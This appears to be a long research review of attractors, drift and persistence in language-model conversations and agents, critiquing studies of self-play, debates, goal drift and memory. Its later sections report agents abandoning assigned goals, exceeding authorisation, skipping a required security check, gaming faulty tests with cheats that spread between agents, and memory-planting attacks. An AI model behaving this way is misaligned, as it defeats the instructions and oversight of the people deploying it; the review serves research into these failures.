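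Such a conversation therefore has no attractor smaller than the whole set of full contexts. It can eventually leave any smaller region, which is metastable at best. However, the software often discards improbable tokens before sampling. Smaller attractors then become possible, because the model may be unable to get from some contexts to others. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for n-gram models, which read only a fixed number of preceding tokens. Their stationary distribution is unique if every context can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period.

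Zekri and colleagues studied a toy model small enough to calculate in full, with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which allows only 14 contexts. They varied the temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely as it rises. The chain reached its stationary distribution in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at 0.2. Noise-driven metastable states also last much longer with less noise.

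For a real model, the theory gives no useful time scale. Zekri and colleagues prove that after n steps the chain's probabilities differ from their long-run values by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps, and the brackets mean rounding down. The probabilities of all T^K destinations add up to 1, so ε can't exceed 1/T^K. GPT-2-small has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full contexts, so this bound takes more than 10⁴⁸¹⁶ tokens to fall to 37%. The model may settle far sooner, but the theorem doesn't show it.

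Most experiments also end long before the window is full. Thirty turns of 300 tokens make 9,000 tokens, less than 5% of a 200,000-token window. The exact state never recurs in such a conversation, so researchers look for recurrence in a summary of it, such as its topic or wording. The summary may not be a Markov chain itself, because two conversations on the same topic may have different chances of leaving that topic.

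### Loops that keep only the latest text

Repeated paraphrasing avoids the problem of a growing context. The model reads only the latest version of a text and rewrites it, so that version is the whole state.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one went into the next round. The texts soon alternated between two similar groups instead of taking on new wordings. The team measured this by comparing each text with the one from two rounds earlier, using edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1). They subtracted the average distance from 1, so perfect alternation scores 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86.

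The instruction helps explain the cycle. The model must produce a wording that differs from the current one, and the most probable such wording is often the one it just replaced. When the prompt also included the previous version and the model had to avoid both, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

Wang and colleagues also disturbed the loop by changing 5% of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 when they randomly inserted and deleted words, and to 0.62 when they swapped words. The text also continued to alternate when they switched randomly between four prompts and when they alternated between four models. This is good evidence that the cycle attracts nearby texts, although changing the text once and then leaving the loop undisturbed would show more clearly how fast they return to the cycle.

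The score only compares texts two rounds apart, so it can't rule out slow drift in addition to the alternation. If the texts were also drifting, round 15 would resemble round 13 more than it resembled round 3. The cycle is a poor analogy for a persona, since it persists when different models take turns and so seems to depend more on the task than on any one model's character.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, compared two instructions in a similar loop. Both loops used the same 8-billion-parameter model, started from the same sentence about music and ran for 50 steps. The first instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. Embeddings of successive versions stayed similar (0.82 to 0.95 on a scale calibrated to human judgements), and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. The second instruction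 was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea. Similarity between successive versions was mostly 0.2 to 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory.

In this work, an "attractor" is the centre of a cluster, which is a run of successive texts that stay close together. By this definition, any long enough stretch with little change has an attractor. At a medium threshold, the fluency loop had one cluster from step 0 to 18 and another from step 21 to 50. The loop left the first cluster without any outside push, so that cluster was not an attractor in the usual sense. A stricter threshold gave five clusters and a looser one gave a single cluster. We would also expect this if the text were drifting gradually and the thresholds cut its path into pieces.

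The method can also miss real attractors. It requires successive texts to be similar, so a loop that alternated between two opposite statements would form no cluster and could be misclassified as exploratory. Comparing texts two steps apart, as Wang and colleagues did, would reveal such a cycle.

### "Spiritual bliss"

The best-known end state appeared in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report on pre-release tests. The copies received minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then expressed effusive gratitude, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or empty space to represent silence.

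In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. The end state is therefore highly reproducible, but we can't tell from whole-transcript totals when a conversation entered it or whether it ever left.

Scoring each turn would give at least a lower limit on how long the state lasts. Suppose 200 conversations each spent ten turns in the state and none left it. With no exits in 2,000 turns, the chance of leaving is probably below 3/2,000, or 0.15%, per turn, and the average stay is longer than about 670 turns. This assumes a constant chance of leaving, which longer conversations would have to confirm.

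The state also appeared in automated safety tests, in which another model gave Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these interactions reached it within 50 turns, a much lower rate than in the open-ended conversations. The tests are still better evidence of attraction, because Claude reached the state from such different starting points and with a partner that had other aims. If the chance of entering were the same at every turn, this rate would mean a 0.28% chance per turn and an average wait of about 360 turns.

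When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the stage of emojis or silence. That end state may therefore depend partly on making the copies keep replying after the conversation has come to a natural close.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, pass on an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which each copy returns a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies. The equation for carry-over from the previous section shows how this could work. Let each reply depend on the speaker's own last reply with strength a and on the partner's latest reply with strength b:

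x(t+1) = a·x(t−1) + b·x(t)

With a = 0.2 and neutral messages from a user, a persona's displacement shrinks by 80% with each reply. When two copies talk to each other with b = 0.75, it shrinks by only about 4% per reply. With b = 0.85, it grows by about 4% per reply until something outside the equation limits it. As in the eye-position integrator, the change is slow when the total feedback, a + b, is close to 1.

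Two copies of a model can therefore sustain a persona for a long time even if neither would keep it for long with anyone else, so their conversation can't show how much inertia a single model has.

Other models may have several end states. Ko and Geiping report that a 2026 LessWrong study by Bricknell found distinct clusters in DeepSeek-V3's conversations, and that the input conversation predicted which cluster a run would reach. We would expect this from a system with several basins, but also from a model that just continues the topic it was given.

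### Endpoints of twenty-turn debates

In a more systematic comparison, Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as free college, zoos and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. One model received reasons to support a statement and the other received reasons to oppose it. The debaters were either copies of the same model ("self-play") or different models ("mixed play"). Seven models took part in the full experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for ten turns.

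Ko and Geiping used SBERT, a separate text-embedding model, to convert every reply into 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for the topic. They call the result a latent space, but it represents the models' text, not their internal activations.

In self-play, the average paths of the different models started close together and gradually separated. Each model's last replies lay in a separate region, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor-like basin. The regions looked similar when both copies had the neutral role of discussant, so the assigned disagreement did not create them. Selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds, and a different embedding model gave broadly similar results.

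To measure how distinct a region is, they took the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model and divided it by the spread of the model's own endpoints (their average squared distance from their centre). They interpret a score above 1 as separation.

| Model | Spread of endpoints | Separation score | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
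| Gemini Flash | 0.072 | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.138 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.300 | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.143 | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 0.574 | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.384 | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.312 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 0.375 | 1.50 | 1.51 |

The formula always gives a score above 1, so a score above 1 is not evidence of separation. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first set plus the average squared distance from its centre to the points of the second. Dividing by the first set's spread gives 1 plus a positive number. Two models with identical endpoints would score exactly 2, and four of the eight models score below 2.

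Even for Gemini Flash, which has the highest score (4.08), only about 1.1 comes from the distance between the centre of its region and that of the nearest other model, GPT-4o mini. The formula itself adds 1, and GPT-4o mini's spread adds about 2.

A low score doesn't prove that two regions overlap either, since a compact group can lie near the middle of a broad one without mixing with it. The silhouette score, which Ko and Geiping also report, is more informative. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when points are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. In a two-dimensional projection of the endpoints, the score was 0.066 when they grouped the endpoints by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. Random regrouping rarely produced a score as extreme as either. The model therefore affects where a debate ends, but only weakly by this measure.

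The last column of the table bears more directly on attraction. If a model had one attractor for all topics, its debates on different topics should become more alike. This happened for three models, while the other five ended with more variation between topics than they started with. The starting values are not ideal for this comparison, because they are identical for six models and so probably describe the shared opening statement. Ko and Geiping also found that debates were still moving away from their opening topic at turn 20, so they may not have settled by the time the experiment stopped.

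### Which model pulls the other

In mixed play, the two models' endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than their self-play endpoints on the same topic. To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line from a model's self-play endpoint, at 0, to its partner's, at 1, and measured how far along this line the model ended up in mixed play. Claude Haiku moved least, with an average of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67, although it had only one partner. GPT-4o mini moved 0.51 further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards it.

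Some of this pull could arise without any influence. Suppose that a model's endpoint varies randomly from one debate to the next and that its partner has no effect. If its self-play debate happened to end unusually far from the partner's, its mixed debate will probably end closer, and this counts as pull. If σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two models' endpoints on one topic and d is the distance between their typical endpoints, the expected pull on A is roughly

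σ_A² / (d² + σ_A² + σ_B²)

If σ_A² equals d² and σ_B² is a quarter of that, A appears to move by 0.44 and B by 0.11. B, the more consistent model, would seem to dominate by 0.33, even though neither had affected the other. Repeating debates on the same topic many times would show how large this effect is. Ko and Geiping estimated that ordinary variation between topics would produce sideways movement of 0.75, compared with the 0.82 observed, but they made no such correction for the pull.

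Their analysis of behaviour gives better evidence of influence because it averages over all turns. A judge model scored how much of each reply commented on the conversation itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. In self-play, Haiku scored 0.33 and the next-highest model scored 0.12. Other models' scores rose by 0.15 on average when they debated with Haiku. In a debate about banning cell phones in schools, Haiku repeatedly asked whether the two had really tested their agreement, and Gemini Flash Lite began to analyse the discussion in the same way.

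The assigned position is the closest thing to a goal in these debates, and it lasted longer in some models than in others. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral views whichever side they had to defend, while Grok kept a strongly supportive stance throughout.

None of this tests whether a model returns to its own region after its partner leaves, because the partner is present until the end. Ko and Geiping could test that by replacing Haiku with a second copy of GPT-4o mini halfway through the conversation. If GPT-4o mini's self-play region is an attractor, the replies should move back towards it, even with Haiku's earlier messages still in the context.

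### A thousand rounds

Conversations also become less varied as they get longer. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two separately trained models reply to each other, starting from a short sentence. Most conversations started coherently but later became repetitive, with both models producing similar text.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three model instances talk for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. Each instance read a short buffer of recent dialogue, plus passages retrieved from a record of earlier rounds. In 15 runs with five models, the vocabulary kept growing, but the embeddings of the text stayed close to where they had started. The cosine distance (0 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 1 for unrelated directions) between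 the first ten rounds and the last 500 averaged only 0.19. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, were more varied.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including different prompts, mixed groups of models and more random sampling. None reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, but the distance of its text from the opening rounds fell from 0.15 to 0.02. At such a high temperature, text can become nonsense from the first round, and an embedding model may place all nonsense in much the same region, so the smaller distance doesn't show that noise strengthens an attractor.

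In one intervention, which comes close to the test that the debates lack, the researchers briefly introduced unrelated outside content every 30 rounds. Over 200 rounds, this didn't reliably increase the conversation's average variety. The conversation may have returned quickly after each interruption, as it would near an attractor, or the interruptions may have hardly moved it. Measuring its distance from its earlier state in the rounds just after each interruption could distinguish these explanations, which an average over the whole run can't do.

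Kong and colleagues also examined the attention heads in some of the models, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on. They suggest that feedback from the models' own text reinforces whatever is already dominant in it, but present this only as a possible mechanism. Another result fits this suggestion: when a single model read only its own output, its movement through the embedding space slowed in the same way, so the effect may not require a conversation.

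## Agents holding a goal under pressure

It is easier to tell whether an agent still holds its goal when the goal determines what it should buy. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a portfolio for a fictional fund, Apex Capital. They used the system prompt to tell the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock on offer served only one of these goals.

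Each step represented a quarter of trading, in which the agent received new prices and messages and then traded. When the agent was under pressure, the messages included news articles about competitors' success and emails from stakeholders complaining about the fund's direction. No message included an instruction to change its goal. But once the agent had bought the wrong stocks, it received articles praising the new strategy, so the environment helped keep the drift going.

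The main drift score compares a run under pressure with a run without it. If the agent invests 80% of its available money in the right group without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. The score covers the whole run so far, so an abrupt change looks gradual. If an agent with a constant budget switched completely to the wrong group after step 10, it would score 0.33 at step 15 and 0.67 at step 30.

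### Repeating what is already in the context

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted over 30 steps, with scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

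In a second task, the agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, then minimise emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, some of which had a profit phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

To find out why the other models drifted, the researchers first replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in most cases, so distance from the instruction does not explain the drift. This result counts against the simplest version of the dilution described earlier, in which an instruction loses influence merely because the context grows. Task-relevant text could still compete with the instruction more strongly than filler does.

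They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The more random replies the context contained, the more the agents drifted. Arike and colleagues conclude that drift comes mainly from pattern-matching, a tendency to continue the behaviour already in the context. They call this experiment only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. The drift score also counts unspent money as drift, so an agent that responds with nonsense gets a high score without adopting the other goal.

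Pattern-matching could explain why goals persist as well as why they drift. An agent that starts by making purchases that serve its goal fills its context with examples of them, and each example makes the next such purchase more likely. Its chance of abandoning the goal would then fall over time, like the chance of escape from the loops that Farid measured. But if the goal changes, the same examples make the agent more likely to keep pursuing the old one.

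### Taking over from a weaker model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a stricter prompt. It scored the agent's current investments instead of averaging over the run, so an agent's score could return to zero. When agents had the profit goal and were pressured to reduce emissions, GPT-4o mini drifted, while the scores of all the newer models stayed at almost zero for 30 steps.

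The newer models did less well when they started from another model's transcript. In the first takeover test, each received the transcript of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, then managed the fund for ten more steps. In the second, the transcript showed GPT-4o mini minimising emissions for 32 steps, as instructed, and continuing to do so for ten more steps after it should have switched to profit.

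Menon and colleagues also tested goal reversal, with each model continuing from its own transcript. After the agent had run for 15 steps with the profit goal, they changed the goal in the original system prompt to minimising emissions. The agent received no separate message about the change, and the pressure now pushed it towards profit.

| Model | Takeover after drift | Takeover after the missed switch | Goal reversal |
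|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | recovers | recovers | follows the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | recovers | no consistent full recovery | follows the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | drifts further | no consistent full recovery | follows the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | recognises the goal but recovers only partly | no consistent full recovery | follows the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no consistent full recovery | no consistent full recovery | keeps the old goal |
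| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | recognises the goal but recovers only partly | no consistent full recovery | mostly follows the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | drifts further | no consistent full recovery | keeps the old goal |

The "thinking" variants write out their reasoning before they act. This clearly changed Claude's behavior in the reversal test. In one run, the thinking variant wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell everything, while the standard variant kept ranking stocks by expected growth.

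Results often varied a lot between runs of the same model. The first takeover test used a single transcript from GPT-4o mini, so another transcript might have produced a different ranking. A general tendency to obey system prompts doesn't explain the results. When the system prompt and a user message gave opposite goals, Qwen followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT family, yet it was among the worst at recovering.

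### Where the history is stored

Both kinds of test look for hysteresis, in which an agent's history changes how it behaves under its present instructions. Under the same system prompt, Qwen resisted pressure for 30 steps on its own but continued GPT-4o mini's drift. In the reversal test, Qwen pursued profit although its prompt gave it the opposing emissions goal. That result is evidence of hysteresis if Qwen would have followed the emissions goal when given it from the start.

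In the takeover tests, however, the new agent's present conditions were not quite the same, because it also inherited a portfolio. In the second test, many models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to reinvest everything.

Such a portfolio can reflect an old goal for many quarters after the agent changes what it buys. Suppose an agent buys low-emission stocks for 42 quarters, then spends all new money on profitable stocks but sells nothing. If its budget is the same every quarter and prices don't change, 42/52, or 81%, of its investments are still in the wrong group, low-emission stocks, ten quarters after the switch. The portfolio is the slow variable here, because the agent's purchases changed at once.

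Results from a second environment are consistent with this. The agent managed a hospital's emergency queue and had to put insured patients first, despite pressure to put the sickest first. Up to four patients left the queue at each step, so earlier decisions mattered for less time. Of the models that took over a drifted run, only Qwen kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler decisions, the length of the runs or the models' own values might explain the difference.

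The portfolio can't explain why Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash made further trades that increased drift after a takeover, or why Claude kept choosing stocks for their growth after the reversal. These models must have been responding to the transcript. The transcript could have affected them through an internal state left over from the earlier steps, or because they reread it.

No internal state could have carried over in the takeover tests, because GPT-4o mini's activations did not pass to its successor, which had to compute its own keys and values from the text. Carryover is also unlikely in the reversal test. The system prompt comes first in the context, and the keys and values of all later tokens depend on it, so the model had to recompute them after the edit. Apart from what the portfolio preserved, the old goal must therefore have acted through text that the model reread.

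Despite this result, stored activations may play a role in an uninterrupted run, since Beckmann and Butlin changed a persona by editing them without changing the text. But the trading agents show that an agent can have hysteresis even when no internal state persists after it reads its context.

In the reversal test, models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. This fits two separate states better than a continuum of goals, but both prompts told the agent to ignore the other goal, which would discourage compromises anyway.

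A fuller test would raise the pressure gradually and then lower it. If an agent has hysteresis, its behaviour follows a different path as the pressure falls, and the area between the two paths measures the effect. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* reports this area for the agents with a built-in emotional state. It was zero without a stored state, 6.85 with moderate inertia and 21.19 with strong inertia. For the trading agent, researchers would also have to reset the portfolio before lowering the pressure, or they would measure the portfolio's inertia instead of the agent's.

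### Drift in coding and in longer runs

Drift also depends on which value the pressure favours. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 tasks in random order, with a rule that favoured one value over another. In one case, the rule required the agent to skip a security check to save time, while the code contained comments in favour of the check. GPT-5 mini at first followed this rule in all ten runs, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

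A slow manifold with a steady flow towards the values learned in training would produce such an asymmetry, and so would two wells of unequal depth. The smooth average doesn't distinguish between the two, as in the earlier two-state example. The comments accumulated as the tasks went on, so the agent may simply have responded to a growing number of arguments.

In the same study's experiments on efficiency and security, one of Grok Code Fast 1's ten runs broke the rule at every step, and the other nine never broke it. Independent violations would almost never all fall in one run, so something kept that agent breaking the rule throughout, perhaps its own earlier code or a feature of that run, such as the order of the tasks.

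Drift can also depend more on the task than on chance. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times and recorded whether agents exceeded their authorisation. Three models drifted in more than half of all runs. On tasks where they drifted at least once, they drifted in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. If drift were independent of the task, a model that drifted in half of all its runs would average 53% on such tasks. But this expected figure rises with the model's overall drift rate, and reaches 80% when that rate is 80%.

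Much longer runs can fail abruptly. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly related to the context window filling up.

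An agent that behaves competently for a long time and then breaks down without recovering could be passing a ghost attractor or leaving a metastable state next to a deeper well. Measuring the time to breakdown over many runs would help distinguish the two, because the times would cluster for a ghost attractor but not for a metastable state. The survey reports high variance between runs, which fits random exits from a metastable state better, but that variance is in overall performance, not in time to breakdown.

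### An equilibrium in eight turns

Dongre and colleagues offer the most explicit dynamical model of drift in language models. As described earlier, they measured how far a model's token probabilities diverged from GPT-4.1's while a user made requests that conflicted with the original instructions. If D(t) is the divergence at turn t, their model is

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where g is the systematic change, η is bounded random noise and δ is the effect of an intervention, such as a reminder of the goal. An equilibrium D* is a level at which the expected change is zero. If g pulls the divergence down when it is above D* and up when it is below, it acts as a restoring force.

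To estimate the equilibrium, they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise

The line crosses zero at D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432, which gives 20.4. With reminders at turns 3 and 6, the estimate fell to 17.6. These are all six fits, with the carry-over 1 + b added:

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Carry-over | R² | Rank correlation | Equilibrium D* |
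|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.957 | 0.04 | 0.49 | −0.321 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.63 | −0.893 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.049 | −0.05 | 0.49 | −0.750 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.536 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.432 | −0.43 | 0.72 | −0.893 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 0.54 | −0.821 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues take the negative slopes as evidence of a restoring force, but independent noise would also give a slope of −1, as explained earlier. Stroke researchers face the same problem when they relate patients' recovery to their initial condition. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* reports that if the initial and later measurements are unrelated, the correlation between initial condition and recovery is about −0.71. According to *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of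 the proportional recovery rule*, observed correlations should be compared with this value rather than with zero, although the paper favors comparing the variances of the two measurements.

Short series add a second bias. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, discuss the estimated carry-over φ in a series of n values. It is too low on average, by approximately

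(1 + 3φ)/n

They warn that this formula is inaccurate for small samples, but it gives the rough size of the bias. With the task's eight turns, the bias for a random walk, which has no restoring force (φ = 1), is about −0.5, so the fitted slope would be around −0.5 instead of zero. For independent noise (φ = 0), the slope would be around −1.13.

The published fits closely resemble independent noise. Their median slope is −1.15, their average R² is 0.53 and their average rank correlation is −0.70. Each fit seems to use only seven changes, because all six rank correlations are values that seven untied pairs can produce. Sørbye and colleagues found a typical error of about 0.26 in the estimated carry-over even with 15 values, so seven changes can't determine it precisely.

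The last fit in the table is incompatible with a stable equilibrium. With a carry-over of −1.44, a deviation of 1 would become −1.44 at the next turn, then 2.07, and would keep growing in size. Dongre and colleagues' bound on the divergence requires a contraction factor between 0 and 1, so the reduction from 20.4 to 17.6 relies on a fitted line that does not meet this condition.

Equilibrium estimates can still be useful as averages. For any such fitted line, D* equals the average divergence minus the ratio of the average change to b. If the series has no overall trend, D* is the average divergence, whether or not a restoring force exists. By this measure, reminders lowered the typical divergence of the 8B model by about 14% but raised that of the 70B model by about 6%.

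Dongre and colleagues' second experiment provides better evidence that reminders help. Models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a purchase. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence of all three models by 6% to 12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the models kept to their goal and character rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. In some cases drift resumed later, which suggests that a reminder acts more like a temporary push than a lasting change of state.

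A slow variable would give a slope near zero, not −1, but measurement noise could hide it. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* notes that measurement error alone biases the slope downwards. If a slow component with a carry-over of 0.95 accounted for a tenth of the variance in D, and independent noise for the rest, the slope would be about −0.9, even though the slow component has a time constant of 19.5 turns. Values ten turns apart would still have a correlation of 0.06, but reliably detecting that would take more than a thousand pairs.

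Newer models also have short memories by the two-state measure that Simhi and colleagues used for factual errors and sycophancy. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the second eigenvalue ranged from −0.01 to 0.40, so the longest time constant was about 1.1 turns. But in the open models that Simhi and colleagues tested, answers from two and three turns back had a small influence beyond that of the latest answer, so a single time constant doesn't fully describe even these simple behaviours.

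### Cheating that carries over

An agent can also acquire a behaviour from other agents and keep it after it stops seeing their example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

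Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of agents who had seen only honest work. GPT-4.1 was also susceptible, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

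Withdrawing the approval only partly reversed the effect. When a line in the record said that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that line. The working code was still in the record, so these agents did not have to invent the cheat, as an agent that had never seen the code would. That may explain why the reversal was only partial, although the result looks like hysteresis.

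Cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and the exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions, then through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but used it under competitive pressure, while others reported it.

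In Vaid's larger experiment, each agent in a network of 256 saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, when networks worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule, so a steady source of bad examples doesn't always lead a group to cheat.

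Vaid tested most directly whether cheating outlasts its cause by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. Both problems were in the same conversation, so the earlier cheat and the agent's response to it were still in the context.

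In another experiment, a new agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. The difference nearly disappeared, as 39% of the new agents cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. With 168 agents in each group, this gap could easily have arisen by chance. The notes passed on little or none of the tendency to cheat that had carried over with the full conversation.

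## Agents that keep memory between sessions

Many deployed agents keep notes like those in Vaid's handover experiment and reread them at the start of each session. Software loads some stored memories and an identity document that describes the agent's name, character and priorities. The agent does its tasks and adds, rewrites or deletes a few entries. Its context then disappears, but the files remain for the next session. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), this kind of memory has become standard in commercial agents, from coding assistants to personal assistants that store a user's preferences.

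If each session changes only a little of the agent's memory files, those files are a slow variable that engineers have built in. Researchers can read them directly, whereas they had to infer the slow variable for aggression in mice from recordings. How long a persona or goal lasts then depends on how fast the files change and on how the agent's own behaviour changes them.

### From activations to weights

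A model's activations change at every token and its context at every message. Memory entries may change a few times per session, and the weights stay fixed unless somebody trains the model further. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides everything slower than the context into five layers and gives each an illustrative rate of change between 0 and 1:

| Layer | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Self-description (the identity document) | 1.00 |
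| Memory | 0.70 |
| Weight changes while the agent is in use | 0.20 |
| Post-training, which shapes a model's default behaviour | 0.05 |
| Pretraining, which gives it its general abilities | 0.02 |

By these rates, the identity document is the fastest layer, although it is meant to keep the agent the same. An agent with permission to edit its own description can replace all of it in one action, so the document changes slowly only if something keeps the edits small. Tallam chose the rates to explain the framework and did not measure them. Neighbouring rates differ by a factor of four at most, so there would be no clear time-scale gap even if the rates were accurate.

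Summaries and resets also make the agent's state jump. When a memory file grows too long, many systems have a model condense it, and one summary can change the memory more than a hundred ordinary sessions do. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the recorded strength of a user's preference can shift as each summary loses detail and the next one starts from what is left. Attackers can also cause jumps, and *DriftGuard* cites attacks that plant a lasting memory through a single tool call or hide instructions that take effect only in a later session. Slow-manifold theory can at best describe how the agent changes between these jumps.

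### A trait that feeds back on itself

Let m be the strength of a trait in the memory file, with −1 for extreme caution, 1 for extreme boldness and 0 for neutrality. The agent reads the file and behaves with a boldness of tanh(βm). The function tanh is S-shaped: it nearly equals its argument for small values and levels off at −1 and 1. The number β measures how strongly the stored trait affects behaviour. At the end of the session, the agent records a little of how it behaved:

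m ← m + ε(tanh(βm) − m)

With ε = 0.02, the latest behaviour replaces 2% of the stored trait. The equation is an illustration, not a fit to any real agent. Close to neutrality, each session multiplies m by 1 − ε(1 − β), which gives three different outcomes:

| Feedback β | Factor per session | A small deviation from neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990 | fades with a time constant of about 100 sessions |
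| 0.9 | 0.998 | fades with a time constant of about 500 sessions |
| 1.2 | 1.004 | grows until the trait settles near 0.66 or −0.66 |

For β below 1, the time constant is approximately 1/(ε(1 − β)). This is the formula for the eye-position integrator, with 1/ε, or 50 sessions, in place of the neuron's time constant. The persistence comes from slow updating, and feedback lengthens it.

For β = 1.2, neutrality is unstable. The trait has two attractors, at the nonzero values of m where tanh(1.2m) equals m, and the sign of the first small deviation determines which one it approaches. Two agents with the same model and instructions can therefore end up with opposite traits. A deviation of 0.01 takes about 900 sessions to reach half its final size, or about two and a half years at one session a day.

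In all three cases, behaviour settles within a session while the trait takes dozens of sessions to change, so the curve of behaviour against m is a slow manifold. Predicting whether the trait will last also requires knowing β, which is hard to estimate from a short trial. After 50 sessions, a deviation of 0.1 has shrunk only to 0.09 if β is 0.9 and grown only to 0.12 if β is 1.2.

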